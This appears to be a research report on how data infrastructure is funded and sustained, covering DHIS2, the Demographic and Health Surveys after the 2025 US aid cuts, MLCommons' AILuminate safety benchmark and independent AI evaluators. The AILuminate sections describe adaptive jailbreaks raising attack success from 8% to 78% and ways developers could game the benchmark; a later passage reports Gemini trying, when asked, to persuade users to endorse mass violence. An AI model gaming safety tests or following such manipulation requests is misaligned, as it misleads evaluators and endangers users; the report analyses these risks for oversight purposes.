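The best evidence on the weaknesses comes from Chaney (2023), *Review of the Health Information Systems Programme (HISP) Model for Supporting Countries*, written for two of the project's funders, the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi. Chaney interviewed 26 people and held workshops with 118 more in Bangladesh, Mali and Uganda. The review collects opinions without trying to verify them, but many of the complaints came from several sides. One complaint was that donors used the software's flexibility for their own purposes, paying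 local groups to build separate DHIS2 systems that duplicated each other within a country when a single system would have served the ministry better.

Another supposed strength is the supply of trained local people. Most leaders of the HISP groups did doctoral research at Oslo, and the groups know the local languages and officials. Interviewees valued this highly. But the groups depended on short contracts, often worked for ministries without pay, and struggled to keep good staff. HISP Bangladesh had 11 employees supporting the largest DHIS2 system in the world. Ministries also lost people they had trained to better-paid jobs at international organisations.

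The skills shortage is most serious in server administration. In its 2023–2025 strategy, the HISP Centre admitted that the pandemic had exposed weak security and a generally low capacity to administer servers in the countries. Chaney found that disease programmes often left servers and data storage out of their budgets, even when their own projects depended on them. HISP says it aims to make itself unnecessary by training ministries to manage alone. Chaney thought this goal was "quite distant" for many of the countries that Gavi and the Global Fund prioritise.

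Routine government reporting is probably the main reason the national systems keep running. Clinics have to report every month regardless of donor interest, and a ministry that switched off DHIS2 would need another way to collect the numbers. Companies' private AI safety tests continue for much the same reason.

However, clinics can report faithfully for years without anyone acting on the data. The HISP Centre's own research found little demand for data, few guidelines on how to use it and a lack of useful feedback to the people who collected it. A donor told Chaney that DHIS2 was used mainly to report to donors and produce national indicators, rather than to improve patients' health. Some countries have done better, such as Nigeria, where combining vaccination and supply data reportedly helped to reduce shortages. Still, there is much stronger evidence that countries keep using DHIS2 than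 that they keep benefiting from it.

Finally, several donors share the cost of one core. *Our Partners* argues that this reduces the risk, since the others can make up for one donor's shortfall. Sharing may also suit donors' desire for credit. According to interview notes on Norad published by UNICEF, funders like to claim successes as their own, which discourages others from joining. An open system gives each of them something to claim, such as its introduction in a new country. But sharing the cost offers little protection when many donors cut back at once, as they did after the pandemic.

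Some of DHIS2's durability also comes from a lack of alternatives. One of Chaney's interviewees complained of a "de facto monopoly" in many places, which kept customers coming back regardless of the quality of the service. The lack of competition helps the system survive but weakens one incentive to improve it.

### What happened after the 2025 aid cuts

Health aid to poorer countries fell by about 21% in 2025, mostly because the United States cut its share by 67%, according to *Financing the transition*. Demographic and health surveys in many countries lost their main donor. DHIS2 fared better, but the cuts affected the core team, the local groups and the ministries differently.

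Funding for the DHIS2 core team began to fall in late 2024 as pandemic money ran out, and the HISP Centre had already cut core staff by 15% when the American cuts made the shortfall worse. CDC and PEPFAR were among the funders in 2022, but DHIS2 (2025) lists no US agency among the participants in the September 2025 investors' meeting. CDC's award to Oslo, worth about $7.5 million over five years, was due to start that same month. The award depended on available funds, so the December 2024 notice doesn't show that Oslo received the money.

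There is little evidence about the local groups. The network had 23 groups in April 2025 and 24 in the strategy for 2026–2028, so it did not collapse, but a group could lose half its staff and still be counted. In Tanzania, the University of Dar es Salaam's DHIS2 Lab kept working, according to its *2025 Annual Progress & Achievement Report* (2026).

HISP surveyed its network in the first months after the cuts and found all the national systems still online and run by local staff. It also found that some countries had stopped collecting data on tuberculosis and certain other programmes because US projects had paid the staff. In others, American agencies had funded the entire DHIS2 technical team, which was then on furlough.

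DATIM, the database in which PEPFAR collected HIV results from around the world, went offline almost overnight. Like the national systems, it was built on DHIS2, so the software does not explain the difference. The US government owned DATIM, while ministries owned the national systems. This is the clearest evidence that ownership mattered, although DATIM also existed to report to the donor that was withdrawing, so a ministry would have had less reason to rescue it. Think Global Health's *Restoring the Lost Records of U.S. Global Health* describes how the loss of American data has made it hard for outsiders to check what the aid achieved.

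HISP's survey was informal, and the organisation had an interest in reporting good news. Being online is also a weak test, since a system can be online while half the clinics have stopped reporting. A February 2025 survey by the Health Data Collaborative found much worse results, with only a third of the systems in its 79 responses fully operational. But 90% of respondents were outside government, so they may have been describing donors' own projects. The two results are compatible if donor-run systems failed and ministry-run ones mostly did not.

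Disruption seems to have been worse for patient records than for routine totals. Kenya's health ministry suddenly lost access to its national electronic medical records in March 2025. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) visited 34 health facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025. Staff at 24 of them reported changes because of the US aid cuts, and some health workers said they were less able to work with electronic records. The study did not examine DHIS2 reporting, so it can't confirm or contradict HISP's survey.

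The first few months were also the easiest, because a server can run for a long time without attention before it fails or someone breaks into it. By the time of its 2026–2028 strategy, the HISP Centre was warning that cuts to national staff and equipment threatened the security and availability of data. *The re-emergence of a data desert for maternal survival* (Gazeley, Filippi and colleagues, 2026) adds that poorer governments may have to choose between data systems and essential health programmes.

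### What ministries sustain and what donors still sustain

Ministry ownership reduced dependence on donors for day-to-day operation. In most countries, clinics kept reporting and officials kept using the system without American money. Some countries are much more independent than others. The maternal and child health bureau in Sri Lanka's health ministry says the government pays for its DHIS2 systems in full, while a country whose technical team was on an American payroll had little more than formal ownership of its system. DHIS2's *New report highlights urgent need to rebuild and sustain health data systems* (2025) describes recommendations by the nonprofit Open Data Watch that governments create permanent posts and dedicated budget lines for such systems, which suggests that many have not done so.

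Government ownership has helped the core software much less. Donors have lately preferred to fund systems in particular countries, which fits their promise to put governments in charge but leaves the University of Oslo with less money for the code all the countries share. Rich countries don't make up the shortfall, just as the big users of Inspect Evals don't make up that project's. More rich countries now use DHIS2 to track diseases, but their purchasing rules seldom allow contributions to free software.

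In May 2026 the HISP Centre introduced the Shared Services Fee, a voluntary charge for each working DHIS2 system. The suggested fee for a public body is $5,000 a year in a low-income country, $10,000 in a lower-middle-income country and $30,000 in a rich country. For companies in rich countries, it is $50,000. Contributors get a say in what the developers work on next, and anyone who doesn't pay can still use the software.

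The centre wants the fee and other paid services to cover 25% of core development costs by 2027. If those costs are close to the long-run average of $8 million a year, the target is $2 million, equivalent to $10,000 from each of 200 systems. DHIS2 is the national health data system in 76 countries. Many of them run several DHIS2 systems, each with its own fee, so 200 is possible, but the fee is voluntary and a very high share of governments would have to pay it. The fee also gives ministries a reason to merge duplicate systems, which would benefit them but reduce the centre's income.

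Even if countries paid the fee in full, DHIS2 might still rely on donors, because the HISP Centre invites countries to include the fee in their grants from the Global Fund and Gavi.

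## The Demographic and Health Surveys: forty years on one main donor

Clinic reports of the kind DHIS2 collects leave out people who never go to a clinic. To learn about them, governments send interviewers to people's homes. More than 90 low- and middle-income countries have done this through the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up in 1984 and supported until early 2025, when the US government withdrew that support in about a month.

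### What the surveys measure

A country typically runs a survey about every five years and interviews between 5,000 and 30,000 households, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. India's latest survey covered nearly 679,000 households (Ray, 2026, *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys*). Interviewers ask about births, child deaths, contraception, vaccination, nutrition, water supply and domestic violence, and some surveys add laboratory tests. The programme also supports separate surveys of malaria and of health facilities.

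In many of these countries most deaths go unregistered, so the surveys are often the only national source of data on deaths. The UN's maternal mortality estimates for 24 countries rely on them alone. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the surveys supply 57% of the under-five mortality data used in the UN's population estimates for the least developed countries, compared with 16% worldwide.

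Much of the surveys' value comes from asking the same questions each time. The 2019–20 survey in Gambia found that 46% of women over 15 had experienced physical violence. *A USAID-funded demographic survey is in peril* (Joshi, 2025) describes how this finding helped lead to a ten-year national gender policy. To learn whether the policy works, Gambia has to ask about violence again in the same way. If the wording changed, nobody could tell whether a different result came from a change in the level of violence or from the new questions. Users of Perspective API had the same problem when its scoring model changed.

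### How a country and a contractor share the work

A government agency, often the national statistics office, runs each survey, and the country owns the data. ICF, an American company that USAID hired to run the programme, supplies the methods and technical help. ICF's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) describes how the data are collected, processed and released. Interviewers record answers on digital forms that flag impossible or contradictory entries. Staff then clean the data, remove identifying details and convert the results to a standard format so that researchers can compare countries. Once the government approves the release, ICF puts the file in a free online archive, which holds more than 15,000 datasets. To get access, researchers register, describe their project and agree not to pass the data on.

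USAID paid for only part of this. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2018 and 2024, governments and other donors added $1.46 for every dollar USAID put into a survey. USAID's share was therefore about 41% (1 ÷ 2.46). But the archive and much of ICF's technical help depended on American money, and every survey used them.

### The termination in February 2025

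ICF's latest contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run from 2024 to 2029. From late January 2025, ICF's staff could not approve new requests for data (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, *When health data go dark*, 2025). PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) dates the formal termination to 24 February. In *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, Jerving (2026) describes the decision as part of the cancellation of more than $76.5 billion in USAID awards, nearly half of the agency's multi-year commitments. The quality of the surveys does not seem to have been the reason for the termination.

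Accounts differ on how many surveys this interrupted. Our World in Data counts 23 countries with surveys in progress, and Jerving reports more than two dozen active surveys. Abdel Ghany (2026), in written evidence to the UK Parliament, reports surveys in progress in 25 countries, among about 60 planned surveys. The figures probably differ because some count countries and others count surveys, and because the sources use different definitions of how much preparation makes a survey "active".

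In ten of the 23 countries, interviewers had finished but the analysis or report was incomplete. One of these countries was the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose previous national data was from 2013–14. South Africa was preparing its first survey in a decade.

ICF kept helping with surveys in Angola, Congo, Ethiopia, Guinea, Togo and Zambia because other funders were also paying for that help. These six surveys are the best evidence that a second source of money protected the work, but they are a small sample.

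### Keeping the archive

ICF used its own money to keep the archive online, but until the middle of 2025 ICF added no datasets and accepted no new research projects. Volunteers saved the published national and regional figures, according to the Data Rescue Project's *USAID’s Demographic and Health Surveys*. They did not save the microdata, which are the anonymised answers of individual people and households. Researchers need the microdata for most new analyses, and the terms of use forbid them to redistribute it.

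Some researchers passed datasets to each other anyway. Abdel Ghany and colleagues warn that this may violate the rights of respondents and statistics offices, and that errors are harder to correct once many unofficial copies exist. The private questions in an AI benchmark would be harder to recover than these datasets, because outsiders have no copies to share.

### The Gates Foundation's rescue

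In July 2025 the Gates Foundation (2025) committed $39.4 million to ICF for 35 months, which takes the programme to June 2028. Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The average yearly value of the two main awards is:

- USAID contract: $236.8 million ÷ 5 = $47.4 million
- Gates grant: $39.4 million × 12 ÷ 35 = $13.5 million

The drop is about 70%, but the two awards do not cover the same work. According to PRB, about 20% of USAID's money went to core work, such as the archive and shared tools, and the rest to surveys in particular countries. If that split held for the last contract, the core work cost about $9.5 million a year. The Gates grant is larger than that, but it must also pay to finish interrupted surveys and start a few new ones, and it does not cover parts of the core work.

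| Part of the programme | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Archive, website and indicator database | Running, with new datasets |
| Household surveys | 16 under way in February, 15 in May |
| User forum and online courses | Little or no staff support |
| Surveys of health facilities | Outside the current effort |
| Revision of the core questionnaire | Paused |
| Partnerships with research institutes in Malawi and Cameroon | Ended |

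ICF had revised the questionnaire every five years, with comments from around the world, and was about to begin the ninth revision when the funding stopped. The pause will do little visible harm at first because countries can keep using the old version, but that version will gradually miss new health problems, much as an old safety benchmark misses new kinds of harm. Abdel Ghany and colleagues already see a gap in data on older adults, whom the surveys have mostly left out.

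USAID's staff also talked regularly with health ministries and statistics offices, and often put them in touch with ICF when a new survey was due. Grants to ICF do not replace that work. Many countries now contact ICF directly, but others have fallen out of contact, and Jerving reports that some may not know the programme still exists.

### The programme in 2026

The programme is smaller but still working. ICF released data from six surveys in the six months to May 2026. *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (Short Fabic, 2026) reports that 5,677 users downloaded more than 450,000 datasets in the first quarter. Fifteen surveys were then under way, down from 25 at the time of the termination, but some of the decline is due to surveys being completed.

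Côte d'Ivoire had only just begun its survey when US funding stopped. By July 2026 the country was running a combined survey with UNICEF, which has a similar survey programme, and had collected 37.8% of the data, according to Connectionivoirienne's *Enquête démographique et de santé (EDS-MICS 2026)* (2026).

Short Fabic, who works for ICF, gives an optimistic account. Abdel Ghany, who uses the data but has no tie to ICF or USAID, was gloomier in August. She told Parliament that training and research on survey methods had stopped and that nobody had set up a governing body for a reformed programme. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts, and Short Fabic also considers governance and long-term finance unsettled.

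### Forty years of funding, then three

Forty years of renewals had made the arrangement look safer than it was. Short Fabic told Jerving that before 2025 the possibility of instability "was not very well surfaced". A longer contract would not have solved the problem, since the US government cancelled this one with about four years left. Several donors would have reduced the risk, though they can all cut back at once, as several of DHIS2's donors did.

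The surveys' reputation did bring rescue funding within five months. Researchers have based at least 9,000 publications on them. A third of the Gates money came from the chief executive's central office because the need was urgent. Few AI safety benchmarks have enough users for their maintainers to expect similar help.

But the rescue replaced a five-year contract from one main funder with a three-year grant from another. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation told a conference in May 2026 that the foundation wanted to give everyone time to find a lasting solution. Efforts to attract other donors had had limited success, and he did not know what the result would be.

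The foundation does make longer commitments. In August 2026 it gave the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation $540.2 million over ten years, according to the University of Washington's *With landmark 10-year investment, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation* (2026). That is $54 million a year, more than the cancelled American contract for the surveys. The institute estimates rates of disease and death worldwide, partly from DHS data. Emergency grants are naturally shorter than planned ones, but the contrast is still odd because the institute's estimates will get worse if countries stop collecting this data.

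ICF has gone furthest in reducing the archive's dependence on one funder and one operator. In May 2026 it invited other organisations to host a full copy, a backup that could go live in an emergency, or a regional part of the collection. Hosts would need to sustain it without outside funding. This would be a sound way to preserve old data, but Abdel Ghany questions whether ICF has the legal rights that its invitation implies. A second copy also would not pay for new surveys.

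### National ownership and its critics

Abdel Ghany and colleagues want a cheaper programme led by the countries where the surveys take place. Legal ownership of the data gave these countries little protection. An American company controlled access to the data, and the American government could end the programme without the countries' consent. In May 2026, The DHS Program (2026) was still inviting statistics offices to ask ICF for copies of their own datasets. Many countries also lacked the money and staff that institutional ownership requires.

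Mexico has managed without the programme since 1987. Its statistics office runs a survey with the health ministry, the women's ministry and other bodies that use the results. PRB also reports that countries that had never relied on USAID money continued their surveys without interruption after the termination.

A survey of statistics offices gives weaker support for national control. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, 2025) compared 31 countries that had used the DHS Program since 2015 with 20 that had run other surveys. More than half of the DHS countries had or expected financial problems and delays, compared with 30–35% of the others. But 13 of the 20 non-DHS countries were upper-middle-income, compared with 7 of the 31 DHS countries, so wealth may explain the difference.

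The main argument against separate national surveys is that their results would be harder to compare. Mexico's questions have drifted from the standard DHS ones, and no version of its data matches the standard files, although its main indicators are still comparable. Khaki and colleagues, many of them based in Africa, want countries to depend less on foreign money but warn that comparability suffers when each country works alone. Of the 31 statistics offices in the task force's survey, 90% said they had benefited from the standard methods.

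Governments could also suppress embarrassing results. ICF's involvement reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since a government already has to approve the release of its data.

Cost may be the harder problem. Of the 65 statistics offices in the task force's results, 45 had lost funding since January 2025. Mark Mather of PRB expects better-resourced countries to continue and others to stop if the programme splits into separate national efforts. ICF hopes AI can make surveys cheaper. In one test, a model drafted a 16-chapter report that was 86% accurate against Lesotho's published report. That could save a lot of writing, but someone would still have to find and correct the errors.

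One compromise would be for every country to ask a small set of agreed questions and choose the rest itself. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on Household Surveys' *Securing the future of demographic and health data* proposes agreed core indicators, shared standards and pooled funding. This would keep the most important comparisons and let countries drop questions they don't need, but donors or governments would still have to fund the pool.

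American funding could also return. The Center for Global Development's *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels* (2026) argues that Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 gives Congress more room to support larger aid budgets. If the surveys received some of that money, they would again depend partly on American elections. The UN working group plans to submit its full blueprint in March 2027, 15 months before the Gates grant ends.

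## AILuminate: a safety benchmark maintained by a membership consortium

Unlike the Demographic and Health Surveys, which depended on one main donor, AILuminate is funded by many companies. This benchmark of how chatbots respond to dangerous or illegal requests belongs to MLCommons, a nonprofit founded in 2020 that grew out of a project to measure how fast computers run AI software. MLCommons' *Our Members* lists more than 125 members, including technology companies, academics and researchers. AILuminate's first full version came out in December 2024, and MLCommons (2024) credits it to experts from universities, civil society and companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

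### What the benchmark tests

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Five categories involve physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas. Five cover other harms: nonviolent crime, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (such as on health or law), are harmful only in some settings.

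MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can ask for the practice set, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons bases its grades on the official set, which it keeps private, and holds more prompts in reserve.

A group of AI models judges whether each of a chatbot's answers breaks the rules. The chatbot's score, S, is the percentage of answers that do. MLCommons compares S with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two safest small models that anyone can download. The last column below shows what each grade would require if the reference were 2%.

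| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1% or less | At most 12 in 12,000 |
| Very Good | S is at most half the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | S is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S is at least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | S is at least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

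No system was near "Excellent" at launch. The other grades get harder to earn as small models become safer, which should delay saturation. But this also means a chatbot could drop a grade without changing, and a "Good" from 2024 may not be equivalent to a "Good" from 2027.

The test covers only conversations of one prompt and one answer, and none of the prompts imitates an expert attacker. In a side study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

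### How MLCommons plans to keep the prompts fresh

In April 2026, MLCommons announced what it calls the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. It is meant to work as follows:

1. MLCommons measures how informative each prompt still is. Warning signs include a prompt that nearly every model now handles safely, or two prompts that give almost the same results.
2. It retires prompts that have stopped being useful and brings in others from the reserve.
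3. After each change, it checks that the set still covers all 12 categories, a range of difficulty and varied language.
4. Any gap becomes a specification for new prompts.
5. Approved contributors write them, and MLCommons records who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why.
6. Where the AI judges can't assess the answers confidently, qualified people do it.

The measurements decide when to replace a prompt, so there is no fixed calendar. They draw on item response theory, which examiners use to design tests such as the SAT. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a model handles a prompt safely is:

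P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how safe the model is, b is how difficult the prompt is, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information the prompt provides about the model is a²P(1 − P). If a is 1, a prompt that the model handles safely half the time provides 0.25 units, and one it handles safely 99% of the time provides about 0.01.

By this measure, a prompt about nerve gas that every model refuses is nearly worthless, but MLCommons will probably have to keep some prompts like this as a minimum check. It will also have to retest the reference models after each rotation, because otherwise a harder set of prompts would make every chatbot look less safe. MLCommons has promised a paper with the exact criteria.

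MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system during 2026, so there are no results yet. AILuminate at least has a maintenance plan, which most of the benchmarks described earlier lacked.

### Who does the work and who pays

Three hired suppliers produced the original prompts. Under the new system, the writers will be MLCommons staff, volunteers from member organisations, members of the public who have qualified, and hired specialists. This should produce more varied prompts at lower cost, but somebody still has to train the volunteers and check their work.

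MLCommons's staff are mostly contractors. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax data, MLCommons had no employees in 2024. It spent $6.2 million of its $8.2 million on consultants, and an outside management company handled most of the administration.

ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* gives the finances since the nonprofit's first year:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
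|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.37 million | $0.60 million | $0.77 million |
| 2021 | $2.32 million | $1.37 million | $0.95 million |
| 2022 | $2.99 million | $1.69 million | $1.30 million |
| 2023 | $4.14 million | $2.91 million | $1.23 million |
| 2024 | $7.82 million | $8.17 million | −$0.35 million |

MLCommons received only $100,000 in donations over the five years, so it has grown almost entirely without charitable grants. But in 2024 it received more from sponsorship ($4.4 million) than from membership dues ($3.1 million). The dues would have covered all of its spending in 2023, but only 38% in 2024. Sponsorship may be less dependable, since a company can sponsor one project and then stop. The filing doesn't name the sponsors or separate AILuminate's costs from those of the speed tests, though spending rose sharply in 2024, the year MLCommons finished AILuminate.

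At the end of 2024, MLCommons had net assets of $4.6 million, enough to cover six to seven months of spending at that year's rate. It could survive losing a few members, but probably not a widespread withdrawal by AI companies.

MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual dues of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for smaller ones, plus a joining fee of the same amount. The page also lists an increase from June 2025. Academics join free and can vote. Nonprofits and government bodies with ten or more employees pay the same rates as companies but have no vote. A government safety institute could therefore pay $18,000 or more a year without getting a vote, although anyone can join the working group that develops AILuminate.

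### How BenchRisk scores longevity

MLCommons' main evidence that AILuminate will last comes from BenchRisk, a system for rating benchmarks. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, identified 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce those risks. They grouped the failures into five dimensions, one of which is longevity. The longevity failures include these:

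- Developers train a model on the test prompts, or adjust its safety features to fit the sample prompts.
- The prompts leak onto the internet.
- Developers can run the test as often as they like.
- A company changes its model but keeps the name.
- The way people use chatbots changes.

Each failure has a severity, s, between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1. A safeguard reduces the severity by a fraction mₛ, the likelihood by a fraction mₗ, or both. The benchmark earns the difference:

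points = s − s(1 − mₛ)(1 − mₗ)

Unlimited testing, for example, has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate does not offer tests on demand, which BenchRisk counts as cutting the likelihood by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such limit and gets no points for this risk. BenchRisk adds up the points and converts them to a scale on which 100 means that safeguards have removed all the known risk.

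AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, while the median across 26 benchmarks was about 5. RealToxicityPrompts, whose results shifted when Perspective API changed, scored zero. AILuminate also had the highest average across the five dimensions, at 74.

The lead is large, but the comparison favours AILuminate. Six of BenchRisk's 11 authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper, so it is odd that MLCommons calls BenchRisk "independent". McGregor and colleagues do mark the three benchmarks that share authors with BenchRisk: AILuminate, its predecessor and a test of social bias. They explain that BenchRisk began as a list of problems found while building AILuminate and its predecessor, and that this probably favours benchmarks scored early.

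The scoring method adds to the advantage. Benchmark authors scored three benchmarks themselves, apparently the same three, and the BenchRisk team confirmed the scores. BenchRisk does not require proof of what benchmark authors report. The team scored the other benchmarks from public documents, so those got no credit for safeguards the documents didn't mention. Five BenchRisk authors who separately rated the bias test agreed only moderately (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement).

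A high longevity score also may not predict how long a benchmark stays useful. McGregor and colleagues measured how quickly models improved on seven older benchmarks, but AILuminate was too new to include. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a longevity score of 52, though the team called the sample "far too small" to support conclusions.

Even if the longevity score predicts how long a test stays informative, it does not account for funding. AILuminate's questionnaire, an early version of BenchRisk, includes no longevity failure in which funding ends or maintainers leave. A benchmark could therefore score well on longevity and still shut down soon afterward.

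### Secrecy and public checking

Much of AILuminate's longevity score comes from secrecy. Private prompts are harder to train on. MLCommons also has good reason to keep the AI judges private, because a company that had them could block every answer they would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score without making its chatbot safe.

Researchers usually want benchmark data to be public. Academic conferences encourage authors to publish their data so that others can repeat the work, and McGregor and colleagues think this explains most of the low longevity scores. Public data also lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the wrong answers in the virology section of MMLU. Nobody outside MLCommons can check AILuminate's official prompts for such mistakes or recalculate a grade.

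The AI judges make mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of uncertainty they observed. The judges tend to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the margin of error can span more than one grade. Comparison with the reference models cancels some of this bias, since the judges make the same kind of error on those models.

MLCommons describes all 24,000 AILuminate prompts as "human-authored", but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the benchmarks that deliberately use language models to produce data. Suppliers had to report whether a model had generated any part of each prompt, so MLCommons could resolve the disagreement by publishing the proportion of prompts with model-generated text.

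Keeping prompts secret doesn't fully protect a benchmark, either, because developers can learn from scores alone. Competitors ran about 10,000 tests on the private ARC-AGI puzzles over four years, and its creators think that entries had become fitted to them. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, companies preparing for an AILuminate grade can take an online practice test that uses the real judges and about half of the full prompt set. This helps honest developers find weaknesses, but a company could also use the feedback to tune a model to the test.

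As a compromise, MLCommons publishes its rules, its testing software and 1,200 sample prompts. It could also let outside researchers examine the official prompts and a sample of the judges' decisions under a confidentiality agreement. The April announcement promises records that outsiders can audit but doesn't name an auditor.

### Companies that pay for the test and take it

The first published results covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google and Meta staff helped write the benchmark, and Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, works at Google. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose whether to have their systems included in the results. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* adds that MLCommons worked with the companies to select which of their models to test. A sponsor that expected a poor grade could therefore stay out, although the four best-known developers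 were included because of public interest. These ties continue, as MLCommons (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among the backers of a new programme to assess the reliability of AI systems.

None of this shows that anyone has changed a grade. The companies' expertise probably improved the test, and their involvement makes them more likely to use it. MLCommons has a conflict-of-interest policy and reminds people at official meetings to disclose changes. Its tax filing lists all nine voting board members as independent, but for tax purposes that mostly means that MLCommons doesn't pay them, and their employers may still have a stake in the results.

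The rules bar developers from training a chatbot simply to refuse the topics in the test, or advertising a grade for a system that differs from the one tested. MLCommons can publicly correct false claims and permanently ban a system, even for an accidental violation. But it relies partly on developers' own declarations, and neither the AILuminate paper nor the April announcement gives an example of a penalty. It is unclear whether MLCommons would ban a product from one of its largest sponsors.

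Ghosh and colleagues list which technical safeguards the first version had and which it lacked:

| Risk | Safeguard in place | Safeguard not in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train on the sample prompts | A licence that forbids it | Signed agreements, or hidden markers that would reveal it |
| The official prompts leak | Private storage, and comparison of scores on old and new prompts | Searches of the internet for leaked prompts |
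| Developers test repeatedly | No official tests on demand | A very low limit on the number of tests |
| Developers copy the AI judges | The judges stay secret | Human judges for every answer |

Private storage also can't fully protect the prompts when a chatbot runs only on its developer's servers, because MLCommons has to send them there. The new system will do this under agreements that stop the developer's abuse filters from blocking the test. These agreements are necessary, but they could also make it easy for a company to recognise and record the test.

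Comparing chatbots' results on old and new prompts is the most useful check on all of this. If a member's chatbot did much better on old prompts than on equally difficult new ones, MLCommons would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained it on the old ones. Publishing these comparisons for members and non-members would give outsiders some evidence of fair treatment without revealing any prompts.

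Secrecy would also complicate a transition if the members stopped paying, because nobody else has AILuminate's official prompts or judges. MLCommons owns the prompts and may release them under a public licence, which would preserve them but end the private test. To keep the test private, MLCommons would have to transfer the prompts and judges to another body that developers and users trusted, and it has not announced a plan to do so.

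## Independent evaluators: project grants, large gifts and audit fees

MLCommons takes money from companies whose chatbots it grades. Most other evaluators outside government and the AI companies have relied on grants and donations, which make them more independent but can run out. Audit fees could become a third source of income now that six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors.

### The AI Safety Fund

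The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropic donors. According to *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), published by the American nonprofit Meridian Institute, an affiliate of the institute would administer the fund and draw on the expertise of the Forum's members. The companies therefore had some influence over the fund from the start but did not run it.

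The fund paid mainly for new research, including new tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two biological weapons benchmarks that grantees finished in early 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts about dangerous bacteria and built tools for using the prompts.

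Maintainers of these benchmarks have to control access as well as repair code. SecureBio offers its questions to company safety teams, regulators and academics, so somebody has to vet requests for as long as people use the test. As of June 2025, Nemesys had not released its prompts, because a review of whether they could help an attacker was still under way.

The fund later gave both organisations further grants for new projects, but the Forum's announcements mention no money for maintaining the earlier tests. SecureBio may be able to maintain its tests anyway because it is an established organisation with other work, including evaluations for Anthropic. WMDP had no such organisation supporting its student authors.

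The fund's call for proposals closed in January 2025. In June, before the winners were announced, Meridian said it was closing. The Forum took over the fund and in December named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Their grants averaged at least $450,000. The change of manager may explain part of the 11-month gap, though some recipients may have received their money before the announcement.

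The transfer kept the fund going but ended its separation from the companies. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described the fund as "administered independently". An industry body now manages grants to evaluators whose findings could embarrass its members. There is no sign that it has favoured projects unlikely to do so. One recipient, FAR.AI, had found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google responded by building its own tests for manipulation and cutting Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

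Still, the fund's independence depended on a contract with one nonprofit and ended when that nonprofit closed. The donors could have chosen another outside manager, but the industry body was already involved and could take over quickly.

### A small grant and a format the US government uses

Project grants can also support tools that become important to governments. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members and is hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, designed a standard format for recording evaluation results. One model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers use different settings and don't record them. A common format makes these differences easier to explain.

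Founders Pledge, which gave the coalition $63,000 in early 2026, says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has adopted the format. The grant pays for a public dashboard of results but not for maintaining the format, which will need changes as evaluators begin to record new kinds of tests. CAISI could maintain its own version, but then its results might stop matching everyone else's.

The same funder gave Apart Research a $200,000 project grant timed to a regulatory deadline. It paid for six months of manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office before the office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. The office will also need such tests for new models, which the six months of work will not cover.

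### METR's donors and its rules on company money

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has received far larger sums. Its first big institutional gift came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for joint work with the policy institute RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR.

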